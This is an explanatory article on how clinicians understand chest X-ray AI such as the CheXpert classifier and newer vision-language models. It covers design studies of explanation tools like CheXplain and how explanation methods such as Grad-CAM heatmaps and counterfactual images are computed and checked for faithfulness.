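# How clinicians interpret automated X-ray analysis, and whether explanations improve their understanding

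## What an X-ray AI reports and what it means for a clinician to understand it

Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and much else, and since the 2010s developers have trained neural networks to find the same things. Such a network often returns only the name of a finding and a number, which the clinician then has to interpret. To help, researchers and manufacturers add explanations, meaning anything shown alongside an AI result to make clear why the AI gave it. It is hard to establish whether explanations improve a clinician's understanding, because a clinician can like an explanation, or be right about the patient, and still seriously misunderstand the software.

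### One X-ray through a classifier

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an X-ray classifier that much later work builds on. An X-ray classifier is a model that takes an X-ray image and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list. CheXpert's list has 14 entries. Twelve are abnormalities, such as edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and the other two are "support devices" and "no finding". The team, at Stanford University, trained convolutional neural networks on 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. These networks learn layers of small visual filters and were the usual design for image recognition at the time.

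The labels came from the written reports rather than from a second look at every image. A radiology report separates observations, meaning what is seen on the image, from the impression, which is the diagnosis or list of possible diagnoses the radiologist draws from them. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that searched each impression for the 14 entries and marked them positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "no evidence of pulmonary edema" gave a negative label, and "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" gave an uncertain one. The team calls all 14 entries observations, although pneumonia is a diagnosis. They included it to cover images that suggested an infection.

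In one of the paper's cases, a patient has a single frontal X-ray showing a large heart and hazy shadowing in the middle and lower parts of both lungs. The network receives the image at 320 by 320 pixels and outputs 14 probabilities, including 0.824 for edema. If there had also been a side view, the system would have processed the two images separately and kept the higher value for each of the 14 probabilities. A board-certified radiologist agreed that the image fits edema caused by the heart, while two other radiologists had marked edema as absent or unlikely. The probability was therefore useful, but the classifier gives no reasons for it and had no access to the patient's history or earlier X-rays. The paper's heatmap for this case comes from a separate calculation on the trained network.

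### Models that write

Newer systems write text. A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model, so it can answer questions about an X-ray or draft a whole report. *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CheXOne, which writes out a chain of reasoning along with its answer. Radiologists judged its draft reports comparable to or better than those of residents (doctors training in radiology) in 55% of cases. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA that comments on the image region by region in the style of a radiologist and answers follow-up questions, such as where the lesion is.

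Some tools still report labelled findings. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a DeepHealth tool that detects and localizes suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). As of June, Aidoc's software for drafting reports on more than 100 findings had only the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). Some research models, such as the one in Microsoft's *Introducing CARE-X*, combine report writing with calibrated predictions. A clinician may therefore see a number, a paragraph or both.

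A written answer from an X-ray AI is easier to read than a probability but can make it harder to tell whether the system used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems (models that anyone can download) 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then swapped the X-ray while keeping the question the same. One medical model answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Four systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. A language model given no image scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that received the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Commercial products may do better, but a fluent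 answer about an X-ray can still come mostly from the wording of the question.

### Who reads the output, and in what form

Radiologists interpret the image themselves and write the report, so an AI label gives them a second opinion to compare with their own reading. Where a resident drafts the report and a senior radiologist reviews it, an AI draft can replace the resident's first draft. Referring physicians, who are not radiologists, order the image and act on the report, for instance by starting antibiotics. Many can read a chest X-ray to some extent, but not well enough to tell whether an AI label for a subtle finding is correct.

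Radiographers take the images. In the UK, some also write diagnoses after extra postgraduate training, and Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, cite a health service review that recommends radiographers report half of all plain X-rays. Medical students read X-rays to learn, and have the least knowledge to help them spot a wrong label. Studies of explanations often recruit these less expert readers deliberately. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, enrolled 85 students and doctors, mainly people trained in chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists, because decision support seems to be most helpful to people with medical training who are not experts in the task.

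Explanations of an X-ray AI's output take several forms. A saliency map, or heatmap, is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the model's output. A bounding box is a rectangle around the place where the model located a finding. A comparison image is another X-ray, from the same patient or a different one, that the software shows beside the current one. A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's X-ray, altered to show what would have to change for the model to give another result. A text explanation gives reasons in words. In *CheXplain*, an explanation tool for the CheXpert classifier, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) also distinguish intrinsic explanations, which describe how the model got from image to result, from justifications, which are outside evidence that the result is right.

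### Five outcomes that come apart

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man who has pneumonia comes to an emergency department with a cough. His chest X-ray has a faint patch at the base of the right lung. The AI result on the screen is "pneumonia, 80%", with a heatmap over the patch. The physician on duty finds the heatmap easy to understand, accepts the result and prescribes antibiotics.

A student asks her why the AI gave that result. She answers that it compared today's X-ray with last year's and found that the patch was new. This is false, because a CheXpert-style classifier takes only today's image as input. Although she diagnosed the patient correctly, relied on the AI, trusts it and feels that she understands it, she does not understand it. The mistake does no harm in this case. The next patient's patch is an old scar, plainly visible on last year's X-ray, but she does not open that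 X-ray because she thinks the AI has already checked it.

Her mistake is realistic. Xie and colleagues watched six physicians and medical students use CheXplain, and two thought the AI had analysed the patient's earlier images. This was an understandable mistake, because the tool displayed those images for comparison.

Conversely, a colleague could understand the classifier well but get the diagnosis wrong. He might know exactly what it uses as input and where its labels came from, distrust it for that reason, overrule it and send the man home untreated.

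Understanding an X-ray AI means having true beliefs about what it takes in, how it works and when it fails. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs a mental model. The feeling of understanding is what a person reports about those beliefs. Trust is the attitude of expecting the AI's advice to be good. Reliance is the behaviour of following that advice in a decision, which researchers call over-reliance when the advice is wrong. Diagnostic accuracy is how often the clinician diagnoses patients correctly, and a clinician can be accurate without AI.

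Studies often measure one of these, frequently trust, and draw conclusions about another. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. At least one of the seven used readers' confidence in their answers as a stand-in for trust.

A study by Rainey and colleagues gives a good reason not to treat trust in an AI as a sign of understanding it. They showed 12 reporting radiographers X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands, with heatmaps and then diagnoses from a convolutional network. Trust was higher when the heatmap agreed with what the radiographer had already marked (correlation magnitude between 0.5 and 0.6), and was less strongly linked to agreement with the diagnosis alone. A radiographer can see that a heatmap matches their own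 reading without knowing how the network works. Hardly any of the radiographers said the AI would change their minds, so even high trust may not lead to reliance. A follow-up experiment from 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust*, measures those three outcomes separately.

Liking an explanation does not show that a person understands the model. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict what the model would do.

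### What a correct account would contain

If understanding an X-ray AI means having true beliefs about it, someone has to specify which beliefs are true. For a classifier like CheXpert's, a clinician should be able to describe five things correctly.

The classifier processes one image at a time. Its input does not include the man's age, his last X-ray or the fact that he has a cough.

In training, the network learned to match images to labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' impressions, all at one hospital. No one gave it rules about what pneumonia looks like, and it does not compare the current image with a stored library of normal and abnormal ones, although people often imagine that it does.

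The probability is difficult to interpret, and most accounts of it would be wrong. A radiologist who helped design CheXplain wanted to know why the AI was only 90% sure and what accounted for the other 10%. "Pneumonia, 80%" is the network's estimate, from the pixels alone, of the chance that the pneumonia label would be positive, not the chance that the patient has pneumonia given everything the hospital knows about him. The meaning of a positive label depends on how the developers handled uncertain labels in training, which the physician can't see on the screen. In the CheXpert training set, 2.44% of studies have a positive pneumonia label and 8.34% an uncertain one. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling the uncertain labels, including counting them all as negative and counting them all as positive. Counting them all as positive would mean that the radiologist had hedged in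 more than three quarters of the "positive" pneumonia examples, so 80% would mean something like "a radiologist would probably raise pneumonia as a possibility". The same 80% would be a much stronger claim if the uncertain labels were counted as negative.

A clinician also needs to know whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that findings given 80% are present about eight times in ten. Irvin and colleagues measured calibration, but their comparison with radiologists covered five findings, which did not include pneumonia. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score, which indicates how strongly the model favours a prediction, from reliability, which needs a separate estimate.

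The account should also identify the region of the image that most affected the result. For the man with the cough, it should show whether the patch at the right base produced the 80%. This kind of explanation is local, because it concerns one result on one image. Facts about the AI's training or typical failures are global and apply to every patient.

Finally, understanding a model's report includes knowing how the model can fail. Durak and colleagues list failures that researchers have found repeatedly in chest X-ray models. Pneumonia models have relied on signs that the image came from a portable machine or a particular hospital, and models for pneumothorax (air around the lung) have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. These cues are called shortcuts, because they accompany the disease in the training data but aren't part of it. A physician who knows this will be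 warier of "pneumonia, 80%" on a bedside X-ray, or on images from a hospital where nobody has tested the model.

The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues suggests that clinicians using a vision-language model also need to know whether its answer depended on the image at all. Asking the model how confident it is will not settle this, because the systems in the audit were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked than when it did not.

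### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation can help a clinician understand an X-ray model only if it accurately describes how the model works, and clinicians cannot tell whether it does just by looking at the explanation. Kayser and colleagues distinguish three properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it is to the person reading it. Explanation correctness is whether what it says about the patient's image is clinically true. In their study, three experienced radiologists rated correctness on a seven-point scale.

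Suppose the man's result came with the sentence "patchy opacity at the right base, consistent with infection". The sentence is correct, because there is a patch at the right base, and plausible, because the physician finds it convincing. But if the 80% came mainly from a "portable" marker in the corner of the image, the sentence is unfaithful, and she could wrongly conclude that the 80% came from the patch. A heatmap highlighting the marker would have looked absurd, but it would have helped her more by showing what the model relied on. Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying kind, because a reader cannot tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

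Vision-language models can learn to give reasons from text that a language model wrote, and that text can include findings the radiologist never reported. For CheXOne, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the question, the right answer and the radiologist's report, and had it write the steps from question to answer, more than four million times. Myronenko and colleagues recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 cases, then had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in that style. In the example they print, the original report covers a chest tube, a small pneumothorax, some fluid and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is clear and the ribs and collarbones are normal, none of which is in the original, and the team accepts this as noise.

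*CheXthought* (2026) provides better data, with 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists in 71 countries. Yet a model trained on radiologists' reasons may still repeat them without using them to reach its answer. Zhang and colleagues examined this in CheXOne and report that its reasoning text causally supports the final answer, which is evidence about faithfulness. Radiologists also found the text clinically factual, but that bears only on whether the explanation is correct.

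## Finding out what clinicians need explained and designing the tool with them

An explanation can be faithful and correct but still not answer any question clinicians have. Before building anything, designers therefore try to find out who will read the AI's output and what those readers want to know. For CheXplain, Xie and colleagues surveyed physicians and radiologists, then designed the screens with three physicians.

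Before running a survey, a team has to decide whose questions it wants to answer. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders about AI that checks on a chest X-ray whether a feeding tube has reached the stomach. They found that every choice of who would use the AI, and at what point in the hospital's routine, involved trade-offs. Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues note in *Multimodal Healthcare AI* (2024) that intensive care doctors look at such an X-ray immediately, whereas a radiologist's report can take days. An explanation for intensive care doctors therefore has to be quick to understand for someone who isn't a radiologist.

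### The same questions for both sides

Xie and colleagues are computer scientists, so they interviewed two radiologists before writing their survey. In 2020 they reported answers from 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists, recruited through personal contacts and social media groups for US medical professionals.

The two groups answered matching questions. Physicians reported what kinds of information radiologists use to explain their results, and radiologists reported what kinds they use to explain results to physicians. The survey included both groups because an explanation involves someone who gives it and someone who receives it. However, recruitment did not pair physicians with the radiologists who read their images, so the survey can compare the two professions but not two accounts of the same conversation.

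In further questions, Xie and colleagues asked only the referring physicians what they would want if the results came from an "AI radiologist", described in the survey as a program that produces, in real time, the observations commonly found in a human radiologist's report. Few such tools were in clinical use, and the researchers call these answers speculative.

Physicians sought explanations from human radiologists because the reports gave them too little information. They wanted more comparisons and fewer vague descriptions of abnormalities. Time was a barrier, since reaching a radiologist took between 15 minutes and a day, and only 56% of participants were satisfied with that. They wanted explanations from AI because they distrusted it. Only a third of the referring physicians expressed trust in an AI radiologist, while 38 of the 39 said they were likely or very likely to trust a human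 one.

The physicians wanted explanations from a radiologist when a specific question had gone unanswered, or when a finding was unusual or critical. The radiologists wanted to know what the physician was looking for. The physicians expected to want an explanation from AI most when they disagreed with it, either because they thought it was wrong or because they couldn't tell who was right.

Both groups said that radiologists most often explain a result by comparing the image with the patient's earlier images or with another kind of scan. Eighteen participants mentioned including a fuller list of possible diagnoses in an explanation. The referring physicians also wanted an AI to mark the area of concern on the X-ray and compare the same region across patients.

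*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, supports the finding about disagreement. It describes clinicians who did not want to check every AI result and wanted to see the underlying logic only when a result surprised them. This is a sensible way to save time, but clinicians who agree with the AI can miss their own misunderstandings of it. The physician who wrongly believed that the AI had compared her patient's X-ray with last year's agreed with its answer, so she would have had no reason to open an explanation that could correct her.

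### What radiologists say they require

Six years after CheXplain, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents in one metropolitan area for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. The survey had 30 questions, nearly all multiple-choice. Most respondents worked mainly with CT and MRI scans, so the results apply to X-rays only by analogy.

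When asked what would make a model explainable, 70% of the residents and 86% of the senior radiologists chose a focus on relevant image features, while 65% and 79% chose heatmaps. Only a third of participants chose counterfactuals. The groups disagreed about standard scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories that radiologists use for breast images. Of the senior radiologists, 86% wanted the model to offer them, but none of the residents did. The groups were small, but a difference between 12 of about 14 senior radiologists and none of 20 residents is unlikely to be due to chance. A designer who consulted only one group would have misjudged whether the other wanted scoring systems.

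Participants' answers about disagreeing with the model were consistent with the CheXplain survey. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would study the model's explanations if it contradicted them, and only three participants said they would then not trust its diagnosis at all.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. Forty-two of the 46 participants said a model must be explainable for them to trust it. Yet most also said that a model with no explanations could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists, which Ketabi and colleagues had not expected. Participants tended to say that transparent training, including the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for training), would make a model more explainable. But 52% of them had no significant experience with machine learning, and probably few would read an account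 of the tuning.

Clinicians seldom ask unprompted how developers sourced or prepared a model's data. In a review of mostly qualitative studies, Liu and colleagues found only three that recorded an interest in this. Fourteen stressed explanations of a result the model had already given, especially which features influenced that result, how certain the model was, and what similar cases looked like. When clinicians are given a list of options, they can endorse explanations they would never have asked for and may never use.

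### Watching clinicians meet a bare prediction

Instead of asking clinicians what they need explained, developers can show them the software and see what questions they raise. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it tried to do this. The team's model estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, not an X-ray. Specialist clinicians otherwise make this judgement by watching the child.

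The developers, two of them specialists in explainable AI, assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of the model's inner workings. They first asked the clinicians what they would need to trust the model, but the clinicians couldn't say. Showing them mock-ups didn't help. The clinicians knew too little about AI to imagine using it, and they were thinking about their real patients.

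So the team gave them a working version that showed only a risk score, hoping the lack of explanation would provoke questions. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each score only after they had decided on further treatment. The first infant's score was 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child, and one asked if she could "see what the model has seen" in the video.

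The developers then spent three days watching how the clinicians reached decisions. Three clinicians once disagreed about a video, and the one who saw signs of cerebral palsy played the same ten seconds three times, pointing, until the others saw them too. Hardly anyone described the signs in words, which may be why interviews had not revealed this way of working. The team responded with a simple graph of the model's risk estimate for each five seconds of video. When the third infant scored 8%, the clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and noticed a clenched fist. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but on its own it is usually a coincidence.

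The model put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, but the clinicians considered it low. The specialist first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians needed a way to check predictions against their own judgement more than they needed an explanation of how the model works. That is a good reason to show where on an X-ray a finding lies. However, the graph showed the clinicians when the risk was higher but not why. The clenched fist was their own explanation, and the model may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians believe that the system reasons as they do.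 The clinicians got what they asked for and found it useful, but their beliefs about how the model works may not have become more accurate. The study is also small, with three clinicians and nine infants, and two of its authors were informants.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, report better results from asking people what they need explained. They studied personnel management software at a German IT consulting company, where 18 interviews produced more distinct needs per participant, for the time they took, than two focus groups or a survey of 188 people. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were repeats, and Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining surveys with interviews. They did not test observation. The two results probably differ mainly because many clinicians have never used diagnostic AI, whereas office workers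 can picture personnel software.

In *It Is a Moving Process*, Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) worked with 16 clinicians who treat a form of lung scarring and found that what the clinicians used explanations for changed over the course of a patient's care. A questionnaire that treats explanations as serving the same purpose throughout will miss these changes.

Observing clinicians takes more time and arranging than surveying them. Sporsem and colleagues spent 73 hours on fieldwork with clinicians in a clinic that first had to give permission, whereas Xie and colleagues reached 77 people with an online form and paid them $20 each. A survey is a reasonable way to learn who wants explanations and when. Taking notes while clinicians use a bare working model seems to be a better guide to what the explanations should contain.

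### Eight features from three physicians

For the second step, Xie and colleagues recruited three physicians from a local medical center who differed in their knowledge of radiology, because they wanted to design for both novices and experts. The radiologist was an expert, the pulmonologist (a lung specialist) knew a lot about X-rays but did not write reports on them, and the allergist knew little.

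The three first saw a plain screen with CheXpert-style findings and no explanation, so that they knew what this kind of AI produces. The researchers then showed them pencil sketches and Google Slides mock-ups, and asked for criticism and further ideas. This process produced eight features. The last column of the table gives the class Xie and colleagues assigned to each.

| Feature | What the user does and sees | Class |
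|---|---|---|
| Specific inquiry | Picks or types keywords for the clinical question, such as chest pain; the AI should then attend only to the relevant regions | Explanation |
| Linked levels | Clicks a region, an observation or an impression and sees which items on the other two levels it connects to | Explanation |
| Contrastive examples | Selects a region of the X-ray and sees the same region in a normal and an abnormal image | Justification |
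| Probability in context | Clicks a finding and sees other X-rays with that finding, lined up from "unlikely" (0%) through "likely" (50%) to "very likely" (100%) | Justification |
| Prevalence and traces | Selects an impression and sees how common it is in a given population, and which observations raised or lowered its probability | Justification |
| Comparison across time | Opens the patient's earlier X-rays beside the current one and can filter for what has changed | Justification |
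| Comparison across patients | Browses other patients' X-rays that match the same inquiry | Justification |
| Urgent mode | Flips a switch and sees only marks for findings that have high confidence and point to something critical | Explanation |

Several features came from individual clinicians' remarks. The allergist said that in a hurry he or she would pick out the important abnormalities and look at the rest later, and the pulmonologist suggested separate modes for urgent and non-urgent cases. These comments led to the tool's urgent mode. The radiologist asked why the AI was only 90% sure, which led to the row of X-rays in order of probability. Clinicians can get a feel for the scale by comparing a 90% image with a 50% one, but the row doesn't explain why the AI was not more certain.

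With three participants, a designer can't tell a personal habit from a professional need. Xie and colleagues noticed that physicians who knew more radiology reasoned from the image to the diagnosis, while those who knew less started from the diagnosis. This may well be true in general, but radiologists also differ among themselves. When checking a trainee's draft report, one of the two radiologists on Yildirim and colleagues' design team looked at the image first, and the other started with the trainee's impression. They also wanted to search for similar images in different ways, one by typing and the other by cutting out a region of the image.

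Co-designers can also bring misconceptions about the AI. CheXplain's radiologist proposed showing "the factors that AI took into consideration", such as the patient's age and smoking history, but a CheXpert-style classifier uses neither. If a team includes everything its participants request, the tool can convey the kind of false belief about the model that it was meant to correct.

### Explanation, justification and who should get which

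The distinction between intrinsic explanations and justifications came out of this work. Xie and colleagues had set out to explain how the AI got from pixels to findings, but survey respondents and co-designers kept asking for information outside the image, such as earlier X-rays or the prevalence of a disease. A year earlier, clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) had similarly seen explainability as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues.

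The distinction is sound, but not all the labels in the table fit it. Urgent mode hides part of the output and doesn't describe how the model works. The inquiry box would change what the AI examines, and the CheXpert network has no input for a question. That network computes its probabilities for pneumonia and edema from the same pixels and does not infer one from the other. The linked levels look most like an intrinsic explanation, but they would misrepresent the network by showing a user who clicks "pneumonia" that the AI based it on edema. The table labels the row of X-rays in order of probability a justification, although it accurately shows the user how the model scores other images.

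Xie and colleagues advise giving more explanation to those who analyse medical data, such as radiologists, and more justification to those who use the results, such as referring physicians. They found that radiologists wanted details such as marks on the image, while referring physicians cared more about outside evidence that the AI was right.

The evidence for this is thin, especially for radiologists. The survey's questions about AI went only to referring physicians, and the six people who later tested the tool were paediatricians, an internist and medical students. The claim about what radiologists want from AI therefore rests largely on the one radiologist who helped with the design. Moreover, the referring physicians had asked in the survey for marks on the X-ray, which would be an intrinsic explanation if the model produced them.

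Later studies support half of the advice. The radiologists in Ketabi and colleagues' survey favoured image features and heatmaps, but 33 of the 46 participants also said that similar cases help them with decisions at least sometimes, so radiologists use justifications too. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians of many kinds, most of them not radiologists, wanted above all to know which features had led to the AI's output. Few of those studies concerned X-rays, but they give no reason to think referring physicians are uninterested in how the model reached its answer.

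It may be better to distinguish clinicians by whether they can check the image themselves. Those in the Norwegian study could judge a video for themselves, so it was enough to tell them where to look. An allergist who can't recognise a subtle opacity gains little from a box around it, and might reasonably prefer last year's X-ray with a radiologist's report.

Whichever physicians receive them, justifications can help them decide whether to accept a result without teaching them anything about the model. Justifications can also give them a false idea of the model, as CheXplain's display of earlier X-rays did. Xie and colleagues recommend that the design show clearly what is and is not input to the model. A line of text on each panel would be enough.

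### A working screen with hand-made contents

CheXplain's next version ran in a web browser, but the AI supplied only part of what users saw. The convolutional network from the CheXpert paper produced the findings. The X-rays, the earlier images and the other patients' images came from the CheXpert dataset, and, according to Xie and colleagues, so did the marked regions. The team prepared the remaining content by hand from medical guidelines, and a radiologist checked it.

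This approach saved the team from building costly software for features that physicians might reject. It can show whether physicians can navigate the screen and which parts they want, but not whether they understand the network better, because the design team supplied much of what they read about the AI's reasoning.

Other teams made different choices about which content should be real and which invented. In 2024, Yildirim and colleagues used click-through mock-ups without any model output to test four ideas for vision-language models, including draft reports and a summary of the patient's earlier images. They decided against using real output because they wanted to know whether the ideas were useful, not how well a model performed. They describe the feedback as speculative. The Norwegian team used a real model but no explanation.

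A third option is to have clinicians shape the model itself, so that the explanation comes from the software. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) presents XpertXAI, a chest X-ray model that scores clinical concepts such as "mass" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and large vessels enter the lung). A radiologist reviewed its explanations for 60 X-rays and judged them fully relevant for all the healthy scans and most of the cancerous ones, apart from some confusion between masses and nodules. Only this radiologist judged whether the explanations made clinical sense, and no clinician had to use them to work out what the model was doing.

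Mock-ups failed in Norway but produced eight features in Xie and colleagues' CheXplain sessions. Two differences may explain this. The CheXplain physicians saw an example of the AI's output first, and they had agreed to take part in design sessions, whereas the Norwegian clinicians regarded the exercise as an interruption. The eight features are also weak evidence that the mock-ups worked, because a willing participant shown a pencil sketch will nearly always suggest something.

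Early drafts are still worth showing to clinicians, if only because developers can misjudge what clinicians find easy to read. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened to look at models that predict heart attacks from patient records. The data scientists thought their bar charts, which showed how much each patient characteristic contributed to a prediction, were simple, but the clinicians found them hard to interpret and too slow for a busy clinic. A simplified version of another display, which showed what would have to change for a patient to count as low-risk, was easier to read but still took considerable time. Some of the changes it listed, such as a lower age, were impossible.

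### Keen participants and popular features

People who volunteer to help design an AI tool tend to be interested in AI. Of the 13 radiologists and clinicians who gave Yildirim and colleagues feedback, 12 were at least somewhat familiar with AI in healthcare and 12 were men. Most were senior, and many also held academic posts. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and then through the participants' contacts. The group considered the ideas valuable, but Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors outside academic medicine might expect something different. Xie and colleagues invited all 39 referring physicians from their survey, along with other medical professionals, to test the finished prototype, and six people took part. The two thirds of surveyed physicians who had not expressed trust in an AI radiologist were probably the least likely to return, although explanations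 are meant to persuade them in particular.

Asking only what people like can mislead designers, even when the group is representative. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022) showed 54 people working in medicine two kinds of heatmap for a convolutional network that looks for growths in images of the bowel. They call a heatmap "intrinsic" if it uses the network's internal activity, and "extrinsic" if it uses only how the output changes when parts of the image are missing. (Both are intrinsic in CheXplain's sense, since both describe what drove the result.) Thirty participants said that only the intrinsic kind would be useful in practice, and three said that only the extrinsic kind would be.

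However, when the participants chose the more helpful heatmap for each of ten images, their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.049, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also rated how much each kind of heatmap had increased their understanding, but the study did not test whether it had. In CheXplain's trial, physicians rated the image comparisons as the most helpful features. These included the display of earlier X-rays, which two of the physicians mistook for input to the AI.

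## Choosing a form of explanation and checking that it reflects the model

Clinicians often ask to see something different from what a model can supply. A physician who wants to know why the AI gave the 70-year-old man "pneumonia, 80%" might get a heatmap, an altered copy of his X-ray, X-rays of similar patients or a paragraph of reasons. The software calculates each of these differently, and some of the calculations hardly involve the classifier. A design team therefore needs to know how the software produces an explanation before deciding to show it, and can run several checks before any clinician sees the tool.

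### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to make a heatmap in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) and applied it mainly to existing convolutional networks that analyse everyday photographs. The method uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each number in a feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at one position. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that X-ray researchers often use, has 1,024 of these maps.

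Suppose the finding is pneumonia. The software takes the network's raw score for pneumonia, y, before the network converts it into a probability. For each position in feature map Aₖ, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the number at that position rose. The average gradient over the whole feature map is that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Z is the number of positions. A positive weight means that the pattern pushes the pneumonia score up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the score down. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces every negative number with zero:

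heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

It then enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

A network with two feature maps, each with four positions, can illustrate the last step. The first map's pattern appears at the top left and has a weight of 0.5. The second map's pattern appears at the top right and has a weight of −0.25.

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
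|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The heatmap is blank in the top right corner, even though that corner counted against pneumonia as strongly as the top left counted for it. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because those pixels probably belong to some other object, and the maps located objects better without them. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but doctors reading a chest X-ray often want to know about evidence against a finding.

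The missing corner can change the meaning of the whole picture. DenseNet-121 averages each feature map and computes its score from a weighted sum of the averages. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) that, for networks of this kind, the values in the map before clipping add up to the score minus a constant. In the example they add up to zero, so the two patterns cancel out and the pneumonia score is what it would have been with neither of them present. But the physician sees only the bright corner and would naturally assume that the network had found something.

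The same calculation can also show the evidence against pneumonia, which the first map leaves out. If the software reverses the sign of the gradients, the map in the example has a 1 at the top right and zeros elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed this second map in the original paper, and a tool could show it beside the first.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. A network that takes a 224-pixel image and ends in 7 by 7 feature maps produces a heatmap with cells 32 pixels wide. The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained took 320-pixel images and ended in 10 by 10 maps, so its cells were also 32 pixels wide, or 4 cm on an X-ray 40 cm across. The coloured blob has smooth edges because the heatmap is enlarged, and those edges don't show where the disease ends.

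For the man with the cough, a faithful heatmap could show the physician that the lower right of the image raised the score more than the upper right did, but not whether the network had responded to the faint patch, a rib crossing it or a wire lying on his chest.

Other methods make heatmaps differently. LIME hides random combinations of small regions, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. These methods can give different results for the same network. When Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest, LIME's results for DenseNet-121 correlated only weakly with those of Grad-CAM and a third method, SHAP (between 0.06 and 0.45). The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against choosing the map that matches their own reading when methods differ. The warning also applies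 to design teams, because a team that chooses a method by asking doctors which maps look right may end up with maps that are plausible but don't reflect the model.

### Altered copies of the patient's X-ray

A counterfactual image can show which change in appearance would alter the result, which a heatmap does not. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) made such images for DenseNet classifiers that each separated healthy X-rays from X-rays with one disease. They trained the classifier and froze it, then trained an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic X-ray, together with an encoder that turns a real X-ray into such a list. They searched for the changes to the numbers that moved the classifier's score the most, and applied them to each patient's image until the classification flipped. This worked for 91% to 95% of images, depending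 on the disease.

The results are easy to read. The software widened the heart in the image to turn "healthy" into "enlarged heart", and filled in the angle where fluid collects to turn "healthy" into "fluid around the lung".

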